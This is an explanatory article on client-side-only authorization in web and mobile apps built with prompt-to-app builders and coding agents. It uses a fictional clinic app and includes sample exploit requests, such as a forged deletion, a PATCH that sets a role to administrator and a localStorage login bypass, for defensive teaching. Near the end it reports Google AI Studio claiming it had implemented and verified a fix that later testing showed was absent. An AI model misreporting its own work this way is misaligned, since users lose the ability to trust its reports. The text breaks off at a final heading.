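# Client-side-only authorization in AI-built web and mobile apps

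## How an app decides who may do what

Client-side-only authorization is a security flaw in which a web or mobile app hides a button, a screen or a row of data from people who should not use it, but its servers still carry out the same action for anyone who requests it directly. Programmers made this mistake long before language models wrote code. It matters more now because people who have never programmed can publish apps. They can describe an app in ordinary language to a prompt-to-app builder, a service such as Lovable, Replit or Base44 that produces and hosts the app, or leave the work to a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps. They will not find the flaw if they check the app only by looking at its screens.

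### One tap, from the button to the database and back

A fictional clinic keeps its appointment book in an app. Four kinds of people can reach the app: a visitor who has not logged in, the patient named in an appointment, another patient, and an administrator at the front desk. Only administrators may delete appointments, so even the patient named in an appointment has to phone the clinic to cancel it.

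An administrator taps Delete beside appointment 4127. The client responds to her tap. It is the part of the app that runs on her own phone or laptop, either in a browser or as an installed app. The client has only copies of the appointments, fetched for display, so to delete one permanently it sends a request, a short message over the internet that amounts to "delete appointment 4127". It includes a token, a string of characters that the login service issued when she typed her password.

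The request goes to the server, the part of the app that runs on machines she does not control. The server includes the database that holds the appointments and any functions (small programs) that requests pass through before reaching it. The server identifies the user from the token, deletes the row from the appointments table and sends back a reply. The client then removes the line from her screen.

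This server answers several requests, including ones to list the day's appointments, book a new one, or delete one. Together they make up its API. Each request is text, and anyone who can write ten lines of code or paste one line into a terminal can send the same text without opening the app. The server can't reliably tell whether a request came from the app.

### Who is asking, and what that person may do

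Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that caller may perform this action on this record. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the two terms separately in its glossary. Its opening example is an airline whose reservation agents can make and cancel bookings but perhaps not print the passenger list, even though they have all identified themselves correctly.

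Code that handles authentication well can still omit authorization altogether. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool that searches source code for such omissions, gives the example of a function that returns an invoice. A login check first lets through any caller who has logged in. The function then fetches the invoice by its number alone, so any customer can read another customer's invoice by changing the number. Adding an owner check, a condition in the query that requires the invoice to belong to the caller's account, fixes this.

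Duarte and colleagues point out that the same faulty function would be correct, unchanged, in an app where invoices are shared documents. So no general rule of programming can determine what the code should refuse, and somebody has to know how the particular business works. Duarte and colleagues write the business's rule as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which holds when user *u* may act on resource *r*. For the clinic, it helps to add the action as a third term, so that permitted(named patient, read, appointment 4127) holds but permitted(named patient, delete, appointment 4127) does not.

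Missing or wrong authorization checks fall under the standard security category of broken access control. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks it first (A01) in its 2025 list of web application risks. Client-side-only authorization is one type of broken access control and has several variants.

### A hidden button and the check that should go with it

In the clinic's client, a few lines decide whether the Delete button appears:

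```jsx
{user.role === "administrator" && (
  <button onClick={() => deleteAppointment(appointment.id)}>
    Delete
  </button>
)}
```

If the logged-in user's role is "administrator", the client draws the button. For everyone else it draws nothing. This is interface gating: hiding or disabling parts of the interface according to the user's role. On the server, the function that answers the delete request should look something like this:

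```js
app.delete("/api/appointments/:id", async (req, res) => {
  const caller = await authenticate(req);         // who is asking?
  if (!caller) return res.sendStatus(401);        // nobody we know
  if (caller.role !== "administrator")            // may they do this?
    return res.sendStatus(403);
  await db.appointments.delete(req.params.id);
  res.sendStatus(204);                            // done
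});
```

The numbers are standard web reply codes: 401 for a request without a valid login, 403 for a logged-in caller who may not do this, and 204 for success. The function must take the caller's role from the server's own records. If it read the role from the request, a patient could write "administrator" there.

Without the two lines that compare the role, the app has client-side-only authorization in its simplest form. It looks the same to everybody. Administrators still see a working button, and patients still see no button. But the server will delete appointment 4127 for any patient who sends the request, because every patient has a valid login.

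Checks in the client cannot replace the missing lines, because the client runs on the user's own device. A patient can open the browser's developer tools and change the value of `user.role` to make the button appear. He can also bypass the client by copying his token from the browser and sending it in a request of his own. An installed mobile app makes this a little harder, since he has to take apart the app's package or record its network traffic, but he has access to both.

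Hiding the button is still worth doing because it spares honest users a needless error and prevents slips. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that many systems of their day had similar features to guard against mistakes but could not stop a determined user from reaching everything stored in them. They classed these systems as unprotected and thought it wrong to claim any security for them.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" lists eight design principles, of which the most relevant to the clinic is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, so authentication has to come first. The principle does not specify where the check should run, but the answer follows from the protection mechanism the paper goes on to describe, in which a guard stands at the only door to each protected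 object. In the paper's model of a shared computer, the guard is a piece of hardware, and only a supervisor program, which ordinary users' programs cannot alter, may change its settings. The paper also lists the user and the line connecting his terminal to the computer among the components "to be viewed with suspicion". Those users worked at typewriter terminals, but a patient's laptop is a fully programmable computer, and half of the clinic's app runs on it.

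### When the browser queries the database directly

In the design above, a programmer writes a server function for each action, such as the delete function. Many AI-built apps have no such functions. The client sends its queries straight to a hosted database, which a company runs together with the login service and the API as one product. Firebase, which Google owns, offered this early. When Firebase (2012) announced its security rules, it told developers that clients could connect directly to its service and that many apps would need no server code. Its current guide, *Secure data in Cloud Firestore*, still directs web and mobile developers to use its login service and Security Rules together, with no server of their own.

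Supabase offers the same arrangement on top of Postgres, a widely used open-source database. It generates an API from the tables, which Supabase's *Securing your data* calls the usual choice for apps that run in the browser. Developers who want their own code between the app and the database can write server functions, which Supabase also hosts. Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757*, a May 2025 entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes Lovable's apps as calling the database directly from the client with a public key and relying exclusively on the database's own rules to keep the contents private.

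Supabase's *API keys* explains that the public key identifies the application making the call, not the person using it. The name "key" misleads people, because every browser that loads the app receives it and anyone can read it in the app's code or in the browser's network inspector. Supabase now calls it the publishable key, but older projects and much of the writing on the subject call it the anon key. The same is true on mobile. *Using Supabase*, from the makers of Expo, a popular toolkit for mobile apps, treats the key and the project's address as public and warns that anyone who has both can query the database. A separate secret key bypasses all the database's row rules and must never leave the server.

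A person who logs in gets a token of their own, which travels beside the public key. Supabase then runs each request under one of two database roles: `anon` if there is no login, `authenticated` if there is one. Another patient who wants appointment 4127 gone would send this:

```
DELETE /rest/v1/appointments?id=eq.4127
apikey: THE_PUBLIC_KEY
Authorization: Bearer HIS_OWN_LOGIN_TOKEN
```

The clinic's own client sends the same three lines when an administrator taps the button, except that the token is hers.

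With hand-written server functions, nobody can delete an appointment through the API until a programmer writes a function for it. In the direct design, requests to read, insert, change and delete rows may be available as soon as the table exists, whether or not any screen uses them. Somebody then has to write rules to restrict these requests, because nothing else does.

### Row-level security

In Supabase those rules are row-level security (RLS), a feature of Postgres that decides, for each caller, which rows of a table he may read or change. The clinic's rule about deletion takes one policy:

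```sql
create policy "Administrators can delete appointments"
on appointments for delete
to authenticated
using (
  exists (
    select 1 from staff
    where staff.user_id = (select auth.uid())
      and staff.role = 'administrator'
  )
);
```

The function `auth.uid()` returns the ID of the logged-in user who made the request. The policy looks up that user in a table called `staff` and allows the deletion only if the user's role there is "administrator". Supabase's *Row Level Security* suggests thinking of a policy as a WHERE clause, a filtering condition, that the database adds to every query. "Delete appointment 4127" becomes "delete appointment 4127 where the caller is an administrator". When another patient sends the request, the condition is false, so no row matches and the appointment stays. The database raises no error because a deletion that matches zero rows still counts as successful.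 Supabase therefore tells developers who test a refused deletion to read the row afterwards to confirm it is still there.

Reading appointments needs a separate policy that lets patients see the appointments that name them and administrators see all of them. The `staff` table needs protection too, since a patient who could add a row to it could become an administrator. Some apps keep the role in the login token instead, and Supabase warns of two problems with this. Users can change their own user metadata, which is one of the fields that feed the token. A token can also be out of date, so an administrator whom the clinic dismissed this morning keeps her role until her token renews. Saltzer and Schroeder had asked designers to be sceptical of remembered authority checks for this reason.

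A policy has no effect until someone switches RLS on for the table. Switching RLS on without writing a policy blocks the database roles `anon` and `authenticated` from every row. The table below assumes that both roles have general permission to use the appointments table, which Supabase long gave them by default.

| RLS on the appointments table | Who can delete an appointment by direct request | What an administrator finds in the app |
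|---|---|---|
| Off | Anyone, logged in or not | Everything works |
| On, no policies | Nobody | An empty appointment book |
| On, policies for both roles that are always true | Anyone, logged in or not | Everything works |
| On, the policy above and a matching one for reading | Administrators | Everything works |

Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public*, which documents a warning from its automatic checker, rates disabled RLS as an "ERROR" because anyone with the project's address can then create, read, change and delete rows. An always-true policy, written `using (true)`, leaves RLS on but filters out no rows. This is appropriate for public information such as opening hours, but it exposes sensitive data such as patient records, and Palmer specifically warns against using it for sensitive data. Limiting the policy to logged-in users helps little if anyone can sign up.

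Of the three wrong settings, only the harmless one causes any trouble inside the app. Saltzer and Schroeder described this asymmetry under another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, which denies access unless the designer has stated when to permit it. If the designer makes a mistake, the system tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains. A scheme that lists what to forbid tends to fail by letting in someone it should have refused, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

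The two services have different defaults. A database created in production mode in Cloud Firestore, a Firebase product, starts with a rule that refuses all reads and writes from clients (Firebase, 2026). In Supabase, the default depends on how the table was created. According to Supabase's *Securing your API*, RLS is on for tables made by hand in the dashboard, but developers who create tables with SQL commands or another tool have to turn it on themselves. Coding agents usually use SQL commands.

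Supabase moved partway towards the safer default in 2026. Before applying any policy, Postgres checks whether the caller's role has a grant, a general permission to use the table for a given operation. Supabase used to issue these grants automatically for every new table. *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (Supabase, 2026) announced that this would stop for new projects from May 30, in a gradual rollout, and for existing projects on October 30. Tables already in existing projects keep their grants. One reason Supabase gave was that agents and AI platforms now create tables, often without human review.

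The new default is a real improvement because it keeps a forgotten table out of reach, but it does less to protect a table that the app uses. The clinic's client cannot show appointments without a grant. When the grant is missing, the database returns an error with a hint that includes the command to add it, which Supabase says lets an agent correct itself. The hint covers only the grant. If RLS is off and the agent does nothing beyond adding the grant, the app can show appointments, but the table is open to every role that received the grant.

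## Forms of the flaw in web and mobile apps

The clinic's app could have authorization flaws other than an appointments table that anyone can read. Duarte and colleagues divide authorization failures into missing checks and checks that test for the wrong person, resource, role or scope. A wrong check is harder to spot because someone skimming the code sees that a check is there.

### A login that runs in the browser

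Some apps leave authentication itself to the client. Suppose the clinic's front desk shares one password and the app handles it like this:

```js
function login(password) {
  if (password === "frontdesk2026") {
    localStorage.setItem("clinic-auth", "authenticated");
    showAppointments();
  }
}
```

Local storage is a small data store that the browser keeps for each website, and the user can read and edit it. When the app next opens, it skips the login form if local storage contains the word "authenticated".

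Wiz, a cloud-security company, published two anonymized examples of password checks that run in the browser, both from live apps made with prompt-to-app builders. In one, the login function compared the typed password with the string "welcometoredacted" and, if they matched, wrote "authenticated" into local storage under the name `app-auth-token`. The other app stored its password, "marketingdocs2025", in a variable and compared the typed text with that. The variable doesn't hide the password from an intruder, because the browser downloads both lines of code.

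He can search the downloaded code for the password, or he can ignore the login form and type one line into the browser's console:

```js
localStorage.setItem("clinic-auth", "authenticated");
```

If the appointments come from a server, he can also get them without the client. `GET /api/appointments` works without a token because this app never issues any. To fix this, the server has to check the password and issue a token, and every function that returns data has to reject callers without one, as the 401 line in the clinic's delete function does. Moving only the password check to the server still leaves the appointments open.

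Wiz sells security products and chose its own examples, so they show that such apps exist but are weak evidence of how common they are. Wiz also says it worked with Lovable to change the builder's system prompt, the standing instructions its model receives, so that the model treats secrets in client code as a security risk.

A login function that runs on the server can also fail to verify who the user is. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined open-source apps identified as AI-written because the first commit (saved change) and at least 90% of all commits and lines of code carried an AI tool's mark. In one of these apps, the server's sign-in function looked up the user by email address and logged the caller in without checking a password. According to a comment in the code, the password check was to be added once the users table had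 a password column, but the app went live without the check. Anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user.

### Passwords in server code that anyone can download

Checking a password on the server also fails if the server's code is public. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, studied Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, three hubs where developers publish trained models along with small apps that run them. The paper calls these "AI-Apps" because they serve a model, and it does not examine whether AI wrote their code. In a collection of 972,546 public apps, the researchers found 65 on Hugging Face and Replicate that compared a password with one written into their own source. An audio app on Replicate did roughly this:

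```python
def predict(prompt, key):
    if key != "THE_PASSWORD":
        raise ValueError("wrong key")
    return generate_audio(prompt)
```

This comparison runs on Replicate's machines, so a user can't edit it out. But Replicate lets people download the app's container image, a package with the code and everything needed to run it, and the password is inside. Replicate does not charge for the start-up time of public apps, so Gu and colleagues suggest that a developer may publish an app to save money and then add a password to keep the public out.

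Other apps used a password of this kind to protect an administrator's panel. A Wichita State University app used real student data to help students choose a major, and its panel recorded what they submitted. Anyone who found the password in the source code could read those submissions. The researchers reported this to the developer. The fix on these hubs is to store the password as a "secret", a value that the platform passes to the running app and that never appears in the code.

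The figure of 65 is a count and doesn't show how common the flaw is in AI-built apps, because the researchers measured their scanner's accuracy on two other flaws and could collect only public apps.

### A guarded screen over an open table

The clinic's front desk has a page that lists everyone's appointments. The client sends anyone else who tries to open it back to the home page:

```jsx
<Route path="/admin" element={
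  user?.role === "administrator"
    ? <AllAppointments />
    : <Navigate to="/" />
} />
```

A patient who types `/admin` into the address bar ends up on the home page. But the list comes from a table in a hosted database. If row-level security is off for that table, or its reading policy is always true, a stranger can get the whole list without logging in:

```
GET /rest/v1/appointments?select=*
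apikey: THE_PUBLIC_KEY
```

The login form may be sound, but this request bypasses it. The authorization check has to be a policy on each table. A clinic app that protects `appointments` but not `messages` still has the flaw. Wiz describes an AI-built company game that collected players' personal details and leaked them, along with their IP addresses, through tables that lacked proper rules.

### A login check without a role check

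The clinic's delete function has this flaw if it lacks the two lines that compare `caller.role` with "administrator". Any patient's token is then enough to delete appointment 4127. In Firebase's Security Rules the same mistake takes one line:

```
allow read, write: if request.auth != null;
```

The condition is true for everyone who has logged in, so it stops nobody at a clinic with open online sign-up.

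In *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances*, MrBruh tried two open rules, one that lets everyone in and one that lets in any logged-in user. Firebase's console showed a warning only for the first, although Google's documentation advises against both. Google answered in January 2026 that some customers open their data on purpose and that it cannot tell which ones. It said it emails customers weekly about both settings and was considering a console warning for the second. It then closed the report as intended behaviour.

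Experienced engineers make this mistake too. Hugging Face shows the button for an app's running logs only to the app's developer, but Gu and colleagues found that the API behind the button gave any Hugging Face user the logs of any public app. Some of those logs contained access keys or the prompts that other people had typed. ModelScope, by contrast, serves its logs only to administrators.

A correct check also has to cover every route, meaning every address at which the server accepts requests. In one of the AI-written apps that Deng and colleagues audited, the agent added a key check to a new group of routes but not to 11 older routes. The same could happen at the clinic if an agent secured the delete function but not an earlier "clear the whole day" function.

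### A role check without an owner check

Patients may read their own appointments. This function lets in patients and administrators and refuses any other kind of account:

```js
app.get("/api/appointments/:id", async (req, res) => {
  const caller = await authenticate(req);
  if (!caller) return res.sendStatus(401);
  if (!["patient", "administrator"].includes(caller.role))
    return res.sendStatus(403);
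  const appt = await db.appointments.find(req.params.id);
  if (!appt) return res.sendStatus(404);
  res.json(appt);
});
```

Another patient has the right role, so `GET /api/appointments/4127` with his token returns an appointment that is none of his business. If he counts upwards from 4127, he can collect the rest of the book. The function needs an owner check before its last line:

```js
  if (caller.role === "patient" && appt.patientId !== caller.id)
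    return res.sendStatus(404);
```

Security researchers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). The function above has two standard guards. Duarte and colleagues point out that code scanners can look for such guards but can't tell whether they are the right ones for the record.

Long random identifiers limit the damage because an attacker can't find valid ones by counting upwards. Replicate gives each task a random 26-character identifier and returns the task's log to anyone who has it. Gu and colleagues considered guessing these identifiers infeasible, so an attacker could read only the logs whose identifiers developers had shared. But an appointment's identifier may appear in an email link or a screenshot, and the server still wouldn't check whose appointment it is.

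### Rows that the server sends and the client hides

The clinic's "My appointments" screen might get its data like this:

```js
const { data } = await supabase.from("appointments").select("*");
const mine = data.filter(a => a.patient_id === user.id);
```

The patient sees two appointments on screen, but the reply to the app's own request contains everybody's names and appointment times. He can read that reply in the network panel of his browser's developer tools without forging a request.

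The obvious repair is to put the condition into the query:

```js
const { data } = await supabase.from("appointments")
  .select("*").eq("patient_id", user.id);
```

This is faster, and the other patients vanish from the network panel. It is not an authorization check, however, because the client still chooses the condition. The patient can send the query again without it and get the full table. A policy makes the database add the condition itself:

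```sql
create policy "Patients can read their own appointments"
on appointments for select
to authenticated
using (patient_id = (select auth.uid()));
```

Administrators need a second policy so that they can see all appointments. Neither policy hides columns. If each appointment has a `staff_notes` column that the patient's screen leaves out, `select("*")` still returns the notes on the patient's own appointments. The simplest solution is to keep the notes in a separate table that only staff can read.

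### Fields that the caller should not set

So far the caller has read or deleted something. He can also write a value that the server ought to decide. Suppose the clinic had stored each person's role in the `profiles` table, next to their phone number, and let people edit their own profile:

```sql
create policy "People can update their own profile"
on profiles for update
to authenticated
using (user_id = (select auth.uid()));
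```

This policy contains a correct owner check. The profile screen has a box for the phone number and none for the role. A patient can still send this:

```
PATCH /rest/v1/profiles?user_id=eq.HIS_OWN_ID
apikey: THE_PUBLIC_KEY
Authorization: Bearer HIS_OWN_LOGIN_TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json

{"role": "administrator"}
```

The faulty write rule lets the change through because the row is his. Every other check that looks up his role in `profiles` then grants him access, even though those checks work as designed.

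Postgres can limit which columns a caller may change:

```sql
revoke update on profiles from authenticated;
grant update (phone) on profiles to authenticated;
```

Administrators log in under the same database role, `authenticated`, so they also lose the ability to change roles this way. They need a server function that checks who they are before making the change. In an app with hand-written functions, the equivalent mistake is to save whatever fields the request contains, and the fix is to copy only the permitted ones. Prices, approval marks and payment records need the same protection as roles.

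### When the client is an installed app

All the requests above also work against a mobile app's server, but the user gets at the client's code and traffic differently. An Android app arrives as an APK, an archive that free tools can unpack. It contains the administrator's screens, even if the app never shows them to patients, as well as the server's address and the public key.

In December 2025, MrBruh used a program to read the Firebase project ID and key from the settings files of the 1.5 million most downloaded Android apps. It found usable settings in 800,000 of them, though many of those apps used Firebase only for analytics. Writing the program took about a month of occasional work, and running it took a week.

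Developers sometimes respond to this with obfuscation, which renames functions and scrambles the code to make it hard to read. This delays an intruder, but the phone still has to send requests that the server understands, and the phone's owner can record them. After seeing one request for appointment 4127, the owner can write one for 4128 without reading any of the app's code.

Certificate pinning makes it harder to record an app's traffic. To read encrypted traffic, the phone's owner usually installs their own certificate and routes the connection through a laptop program that impersonates the server. A pinned app refuses this connection because it accepts only certificates that its developers listed in advance. Pinning protects users well from strangers on the same network, but it does little against the phone's owner, who can alter their copy of the app to remove the check. The check also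 runs in the app and verifies only the server. It doesn't help the server identify the caller, and other programs can send requests without performing the check.

Neither measure would have helped in the documented mobile cases, where the server lacked the necessary check. After reading the settings of those 800,000 apps, MrBruh's scanner tried to register a dummy account with each project and requested the number of entries in its "users" collection. 11,126 projects returned a count, for a total of 1.43 billion user records. MrBruh requested only the count and inferred the kind of data from an earlier scan of websites. A month after MrBruh emailed the developers, 228 of the projects had been fixed. The scan did not cover who or what had written the apps.

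404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that Chat & Ask AI, which claims more than 50 million users, let anyone become an "authenticated" Firebase user and read the app's storage. A researcher said he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, including questions about suicide. 404 Media's *Multiple Hackers Warned Anti-Porn App Quittr About Security Issue for Months* reports the same misconfiguration in an app where users wrote confessions about watching pornography. 404 Media's *App for Quitting Porn Leaked Users Masturbation Habits* put the number of affected users at more than 600,000, of whom 100,000 identified as minors. In July 2025, one of the people who warned Quittr explained that a key in the client is normal for Firebase and that the developers only had to write security rules. The developers fixed the problem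 in March 2026 or shortly before. Neither app is known to have been built with AI. Chat & Ask AI is an "AI app" because it passes messages to language models.

The same ambiguity affects other reports. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) found three apps whose Firebase databases could be opened by anyone with the address, but could not establish whether the contents came from real patients or test accounts. In that paper, "AI-based" describes what the chatbots do, not how they were built. heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* covers Firehound, a public list of 198 iOS apps, 196 of them with accessible data. It notes that the criteria for checking apps are unclear, so the list can't be used to estimate what share of iOS apps is open, let alone what share of AI-written ones.

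Writers have blamed AI-written code for flaws in two dating apps. One of them, Sapphos, a Brazilian app for lesbian women, asked users for a selfie with an identity document. According to Antoniuk's *Brazil lesbian dating app shuts down after security flaw*, the app's API reportedly lacked an owner check, which let outsiders fetch those photos and other personal details from other people's accounts. The developers deleted the database and notified about 17,000 users. BornCity's *Vibe Coding Fail* says AI wrote the app but also admits, "I don't really have much information about it."

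Tea, an app where women share notes about men they might date, left about 72,000 images in an unprotected Firebase storage bucket. About 13,000 of them were selfies and identity documents. Digital Watch's *Women-only dating app Tea suffers catastrophic data leak* attributes this to AI-generated code. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *Official statement from Tea*, the company calls the bucket a legacy system with data from before February 2024. If so, the bucket predates the boom in prompt-to-app builders, though not coding assistants in general. Gruber (2025) relays a 404 Media report of a second exposed database with messages from the previous week, which the company's explanation does not cover. None of this establishes who wrote the code for either system.

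The dating app Raw had a similar fault. INCIBE's *Vulnerability in dating application reveals users' personal and location information* reports that TechCrunch could open users' birth dates and locations in a web browser without logging in. It is not established that AI wrote Raw's code either. Deng and colleagues do establish that AI built the apps they studied, but 96% of those were web apps, and the audit covered only the web apps. The mobile cases therefore show what happens when a phone app's server lacks an authorization check, but not how often AI tools omit one.

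### Apps with no login at all

News reports often group these flaws with a simpler one, in which people publish an internal tool without adding a login. Wiz lists this as a separate risk and found company knowledge bases and chatbots on the open internet that their owners had not meant to make public. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports a similar finding by researchers, who said that some app-building tools made apps public by default and that search engines had indexed many of these apps. Axios itself opened one app with details of clinical trials across the UK and another with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information.

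These apps have no interface gating, so a visitor can see everything through the ordinary screens, without forging requests or using developer tools. The owner can fix this by making the app private or adding a login, provided the server enforces the restriction. The owner can also find the problem by opening the app's address in a browser where they haven't logged in. The same check would not reveal an open table behind a clinic app's working login page, because the owner would see only that page.

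## Why clicking through an app cannot reveal the flaw

The clinic's owner would not find the open table by logging in either, even if he tried every button with every kind of account. Comparing two imaginary servers shows why.

### Two servers behind one interface

Suppose the clinic runs the same client in front of two servers. The strict server enforces the clinic's policy by checking that permitted(caller, action, record) holds before it carries out a request, and it refuses the request if not. The open server carries out every request without this check. The servers are otherwise identical. They share a login service, so both reject a wrong password, and they start with the same appointments.

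A click-through test is a series of steps through the visible interface, such as tapping a button, filling in a form, or logging out and back in as another user. The tester chooses each step based on what the screens have shown so far and gives a verdict at the end. Suppose the gating is complete, meaning the client offers each user only permitted actions and requests only rows that the user may read.

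Under these assumptions, the client and the database are each in the same state after any number of steps, whichever of the two servers is used. The client's state is everything it holds in memory and shows on the screen. This follows by induction, because the claim holds before the first step and every step preserves it.

Before the first step, both clients show the login page and both databases hold the same appointments. If the claim holds after *k* steps, the tester has seen the same screens with both servers, so she takes the same next step with each. The client runs the same code on the same data, so it sends the same requests, if any. Because the gating is complete, the policy permits all of them. The strict server therefore carries them out, and so does the open server, which carries out every request. The same operations on the same data produce the same changes and replies, so the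 claim also holds after *k* + 1 steps.

The strict and open servers differ only in how they treat forbidden requests, and this client never sends one. Both servers therefore produce the same screens, so a click-through test that passes with the strict server also passes with the open one. This is true however many steps the test takes and whether a person or a program does the clicking.

The proof assumes that the clock and any random numbers are the same on both sides. The strict server's checks may also delay its reply by a few milliseconds, which nobody would notice on a screen.

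### When the client hides rows that it has received

An assumption of the proof fails when the clinic's "My appointments" screen fetches the whole table and filters it in the client. The strict server, which uses row-level security, returns only the patient's two appointments, while the open server returns everybody's. The two clients then hold different data but display the same two appointments.

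A weaker version of the argument still holds. The screens and databases match after every step, as long as everything the client shows and every later request it sends depend only on the rows it kept.

A badly written client can break that condition. If it counts the rows before filtering them, the patient might see "63 appointments" above a list of two. If it fetches 20 rows at a time and then filters them, his first page might be empty because all 20 belonged to other people. He would probably report a missing appointment rather than a leak. A coding agent could fix the page by adding the patient's ID to the query, but this would leave the table open.

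### Where the assumptions fail

Few real interfaces hide every control that a user shouldn't have, so a tester can find evidence of the flaw by luck. Suppose the agent that built the clinic's app hid the Delete button in the list of appointments but forgot the one on the page for a single appointment. A tester logged in as a patient taps it. The strict server rejects the request and the client shows an error, while the open server deletes the appointment. That deletion is real evidence of the flaw, but it looks like a button in the wrong place. If she asks the agent to hide the button and it does only that, the server is no safer and the flaw is harder to find.

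A typed address can have the same effect. Some clients hide the link to `/admin` from patients but don't guard the page. A patient who types the address gets the page, and the client requests everyone's appointments. Only the open server sends them. If the client redirects him to the home page, as the clinic's route guard does, he learns nothing about the server.

A stale tab can also produce a forbidden request. An administrator has the appointment list open when a colleague on another computer changes her role to patient. Her tab keeps showing the Delete buttons because the client still has her old role. If she taps one, the strict server looks up her current role and refuses the request, while the open server deletes the appointment. To see this difference, a tester would need two sessions and a reason to change the role while the list is open.

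Finally, the tester may open the browser's network panel, which will show her if the client downloads the whole table. But if the client puts the patient's ID into its query, the replies are the same whether or not the server checks authorization. She also won't find a patient's request to delete an appointment, because the client never sends one. The traffic shows her the format of the app's requests, but she has to send a deletion request herself to learn whether the server would refuse it.

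### A browser test that passes on both servers

Programmers often automate click-through tests. The one below uses Playwright, a common tool for controlling a browser from code. The function `logIn` fills in the login form.

```js
test("a patient does not see Delete", async ({ page }) => {
  await logIn(page, "other-patient@example.com");
  await page.goto("/appointments");
  await expect(page.getByText("My appointments")).toBeVisible();
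  await expect(page.getByRole("button", { name: "Delete" }))
    .toHaveCount(0);
});
```

The test logs in as a patient, waits for the appointments screen and checks that it has no Delete button. It passes on both the strict server and the open server, because only the client hides the button.

The test is useful because it fails if a later edit makes the button visible to patients, and somebody can then repair the screen. But it only checks that the button is hidden from patients, not that the server would refuse a patient's request to delete an appointment. If the programmer had named the test "patients cannot delete appointments", a list of passed tests would include a claim that nobody had checked.

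### A request that separates them

A direct-request test skips the screen. It logs in as a patient, sends the forbidden request and checks that the appointment is still there:

```js
const url = "/api/appointments/4127";
const as = token => ({ headers: { Authorization: `Bearer ${token}` } });

test("only administrators can delete", async ({ request }) => {
  const patient = await tokenFor("other-patient@example.com");
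  const admin = await tokenFor("frontdesk@example.com");

  await request.delete(url, as(patient));
  const before = await request.get(url, as(admin));
  expect(before.status()).toBe(200);      // still there

  await request.delete(url, as(admin));
  const after = await request.get(url, as(admin));
  expect(after.status()).toBe(404);       // now gone
});
```

On the open server, the patient's request deletes the appointment. The administrator's request to read it then returns 404 instead of 200, so the test fails. On the strict server, the appointment is still there after the patient's request, and the test continues.

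The test reads the appointment afterwards because the reply code alone can mislead, as it does when row-level security blocks a deletion. The administrator's deletion at the end is a control. Without it, the test would also pass if a mistyped address kept the request from reaching the delete function, since the appointment would still be there. Because the open server does delete the appointment, the test should run on a copy of the app with invented patients.

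| Test | Strict server | Open server |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator taps Delete and the appointment disappears | Pass | Pass |
| A patient's screen has no Delete button | Pass | Pass |
| A patient's screen lists only his own appointments | Pass | Pass |
| A patient requests deletion of 4127 and the appointment remains | Pass | Fail |
| A visitor requests the whole table and receives no rows | Pass | Fail |

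Playwright runs both of the tests above, but only a direct-request test lets the tester choose which requests to send. In a click-through test, the client's code determines them. An AI agent that controls a browser could also send a forbidden request by running a line of code in the console, but that goes beyond clicking through the app.

In one real case, Hugging Face hid the log button on other users' apps, but Gu and colleagues found that the API behind it was open. Clicking through such an app could not have revealed this because the button wasn't there.

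One direct-request test covers one kind of caller, one action and one record. The clinic needs many more such tests, which a programmer can derive from a table of permissions. Duarte and colleagues describe a family of tools that automate the work by sending requests from different accounts and comparing the responses.

### Demos, and builders who don't program

A demo is a click-through test performed for an audience. The presenter logs in, books an appointment, moves it to Thursday and deletes it. She might then log in as a patient to show that the Delete button is gone. The audience would see the same thing whether or not the server checked permissions. Most demos are also less thorough than a test because the presenter sticks to what she expects to work.

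People who build apps by prompting rely heavily on this kind of observation. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) describes "vibe coding" as generating software through prompts, judging it mainly by running it, and prompting again when something is wrong. Its survey covered 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professional developers who work this way. The groups had similar opinions of the code's quality and were similarly aware of its weaknesses, but they differed in how they checked it. Non-developers were the only group in which anyone reported never checking AI-generated code before using it, while about 45% of the professionals said they always did. The answers are self-reported and concern checking in general, so they don't show how many professionals would have sent the clinic a forbidden request.

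*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports similar findings from 518 first-hand descriptions in 101 informal sources. Skipping testing, trusting the AI uncritically and asking it to check its own work were all widespread. People who write about their projects online are not a representative sample, so this is better evidence that the habits exist than of how common they are.

Clicking through an app does not show whether the server enforces authorization, because the interface never makes the requests that the server should refuse. Users can reasonably judge much of the rest of an app by eye. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) points out that an app with a graphical interface can be hard for a person to write but easy to evaluate, because its design and behaviour are visible. For example, a non-programmer can see that a calendar starts on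 the wrong day and ask for a correction.

In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, Mancas and Mancas (2026) had Google AI Studio build a database of school trips from instructions in Romanian. They tested its forms, queries and reports and sent back lists of bugs. Most of the bugs involved sorting, misaligned columns or missing place names, but one resembled the clinic's flaw. The form's calendar blocked birth dates before 2013, but the app stored any date typed by hand. They rightly asked AI Studio to enforce every rule no matter how a value is updated. AI Studio replied that it had implemented and verified everything, but in the next round of testing the form still accepted typed dates as early as the year 1.

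They found this bug because the form had a second way to enter a date. A direct request is another way in, but no screen offers it. Their first two lists contain nothing about who may read or change a record. They conclude that even non-developers can obtain a "bug-free" app, but this kind of testing supports only the claim that the testers stopped seeing bugs on the screens they used.

A more careful non-expert would have the same difficulty. To send the forbidden request, she must know that the server accepts requests from programs other than her app, find the address to send it to, and copy a login token. She wouldn't learn any of this from using the app normally. The app shows no error, and patients who have never tried the forbidden action have no reason to complain.

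### How Vibe Code Bench grades the apps that models build

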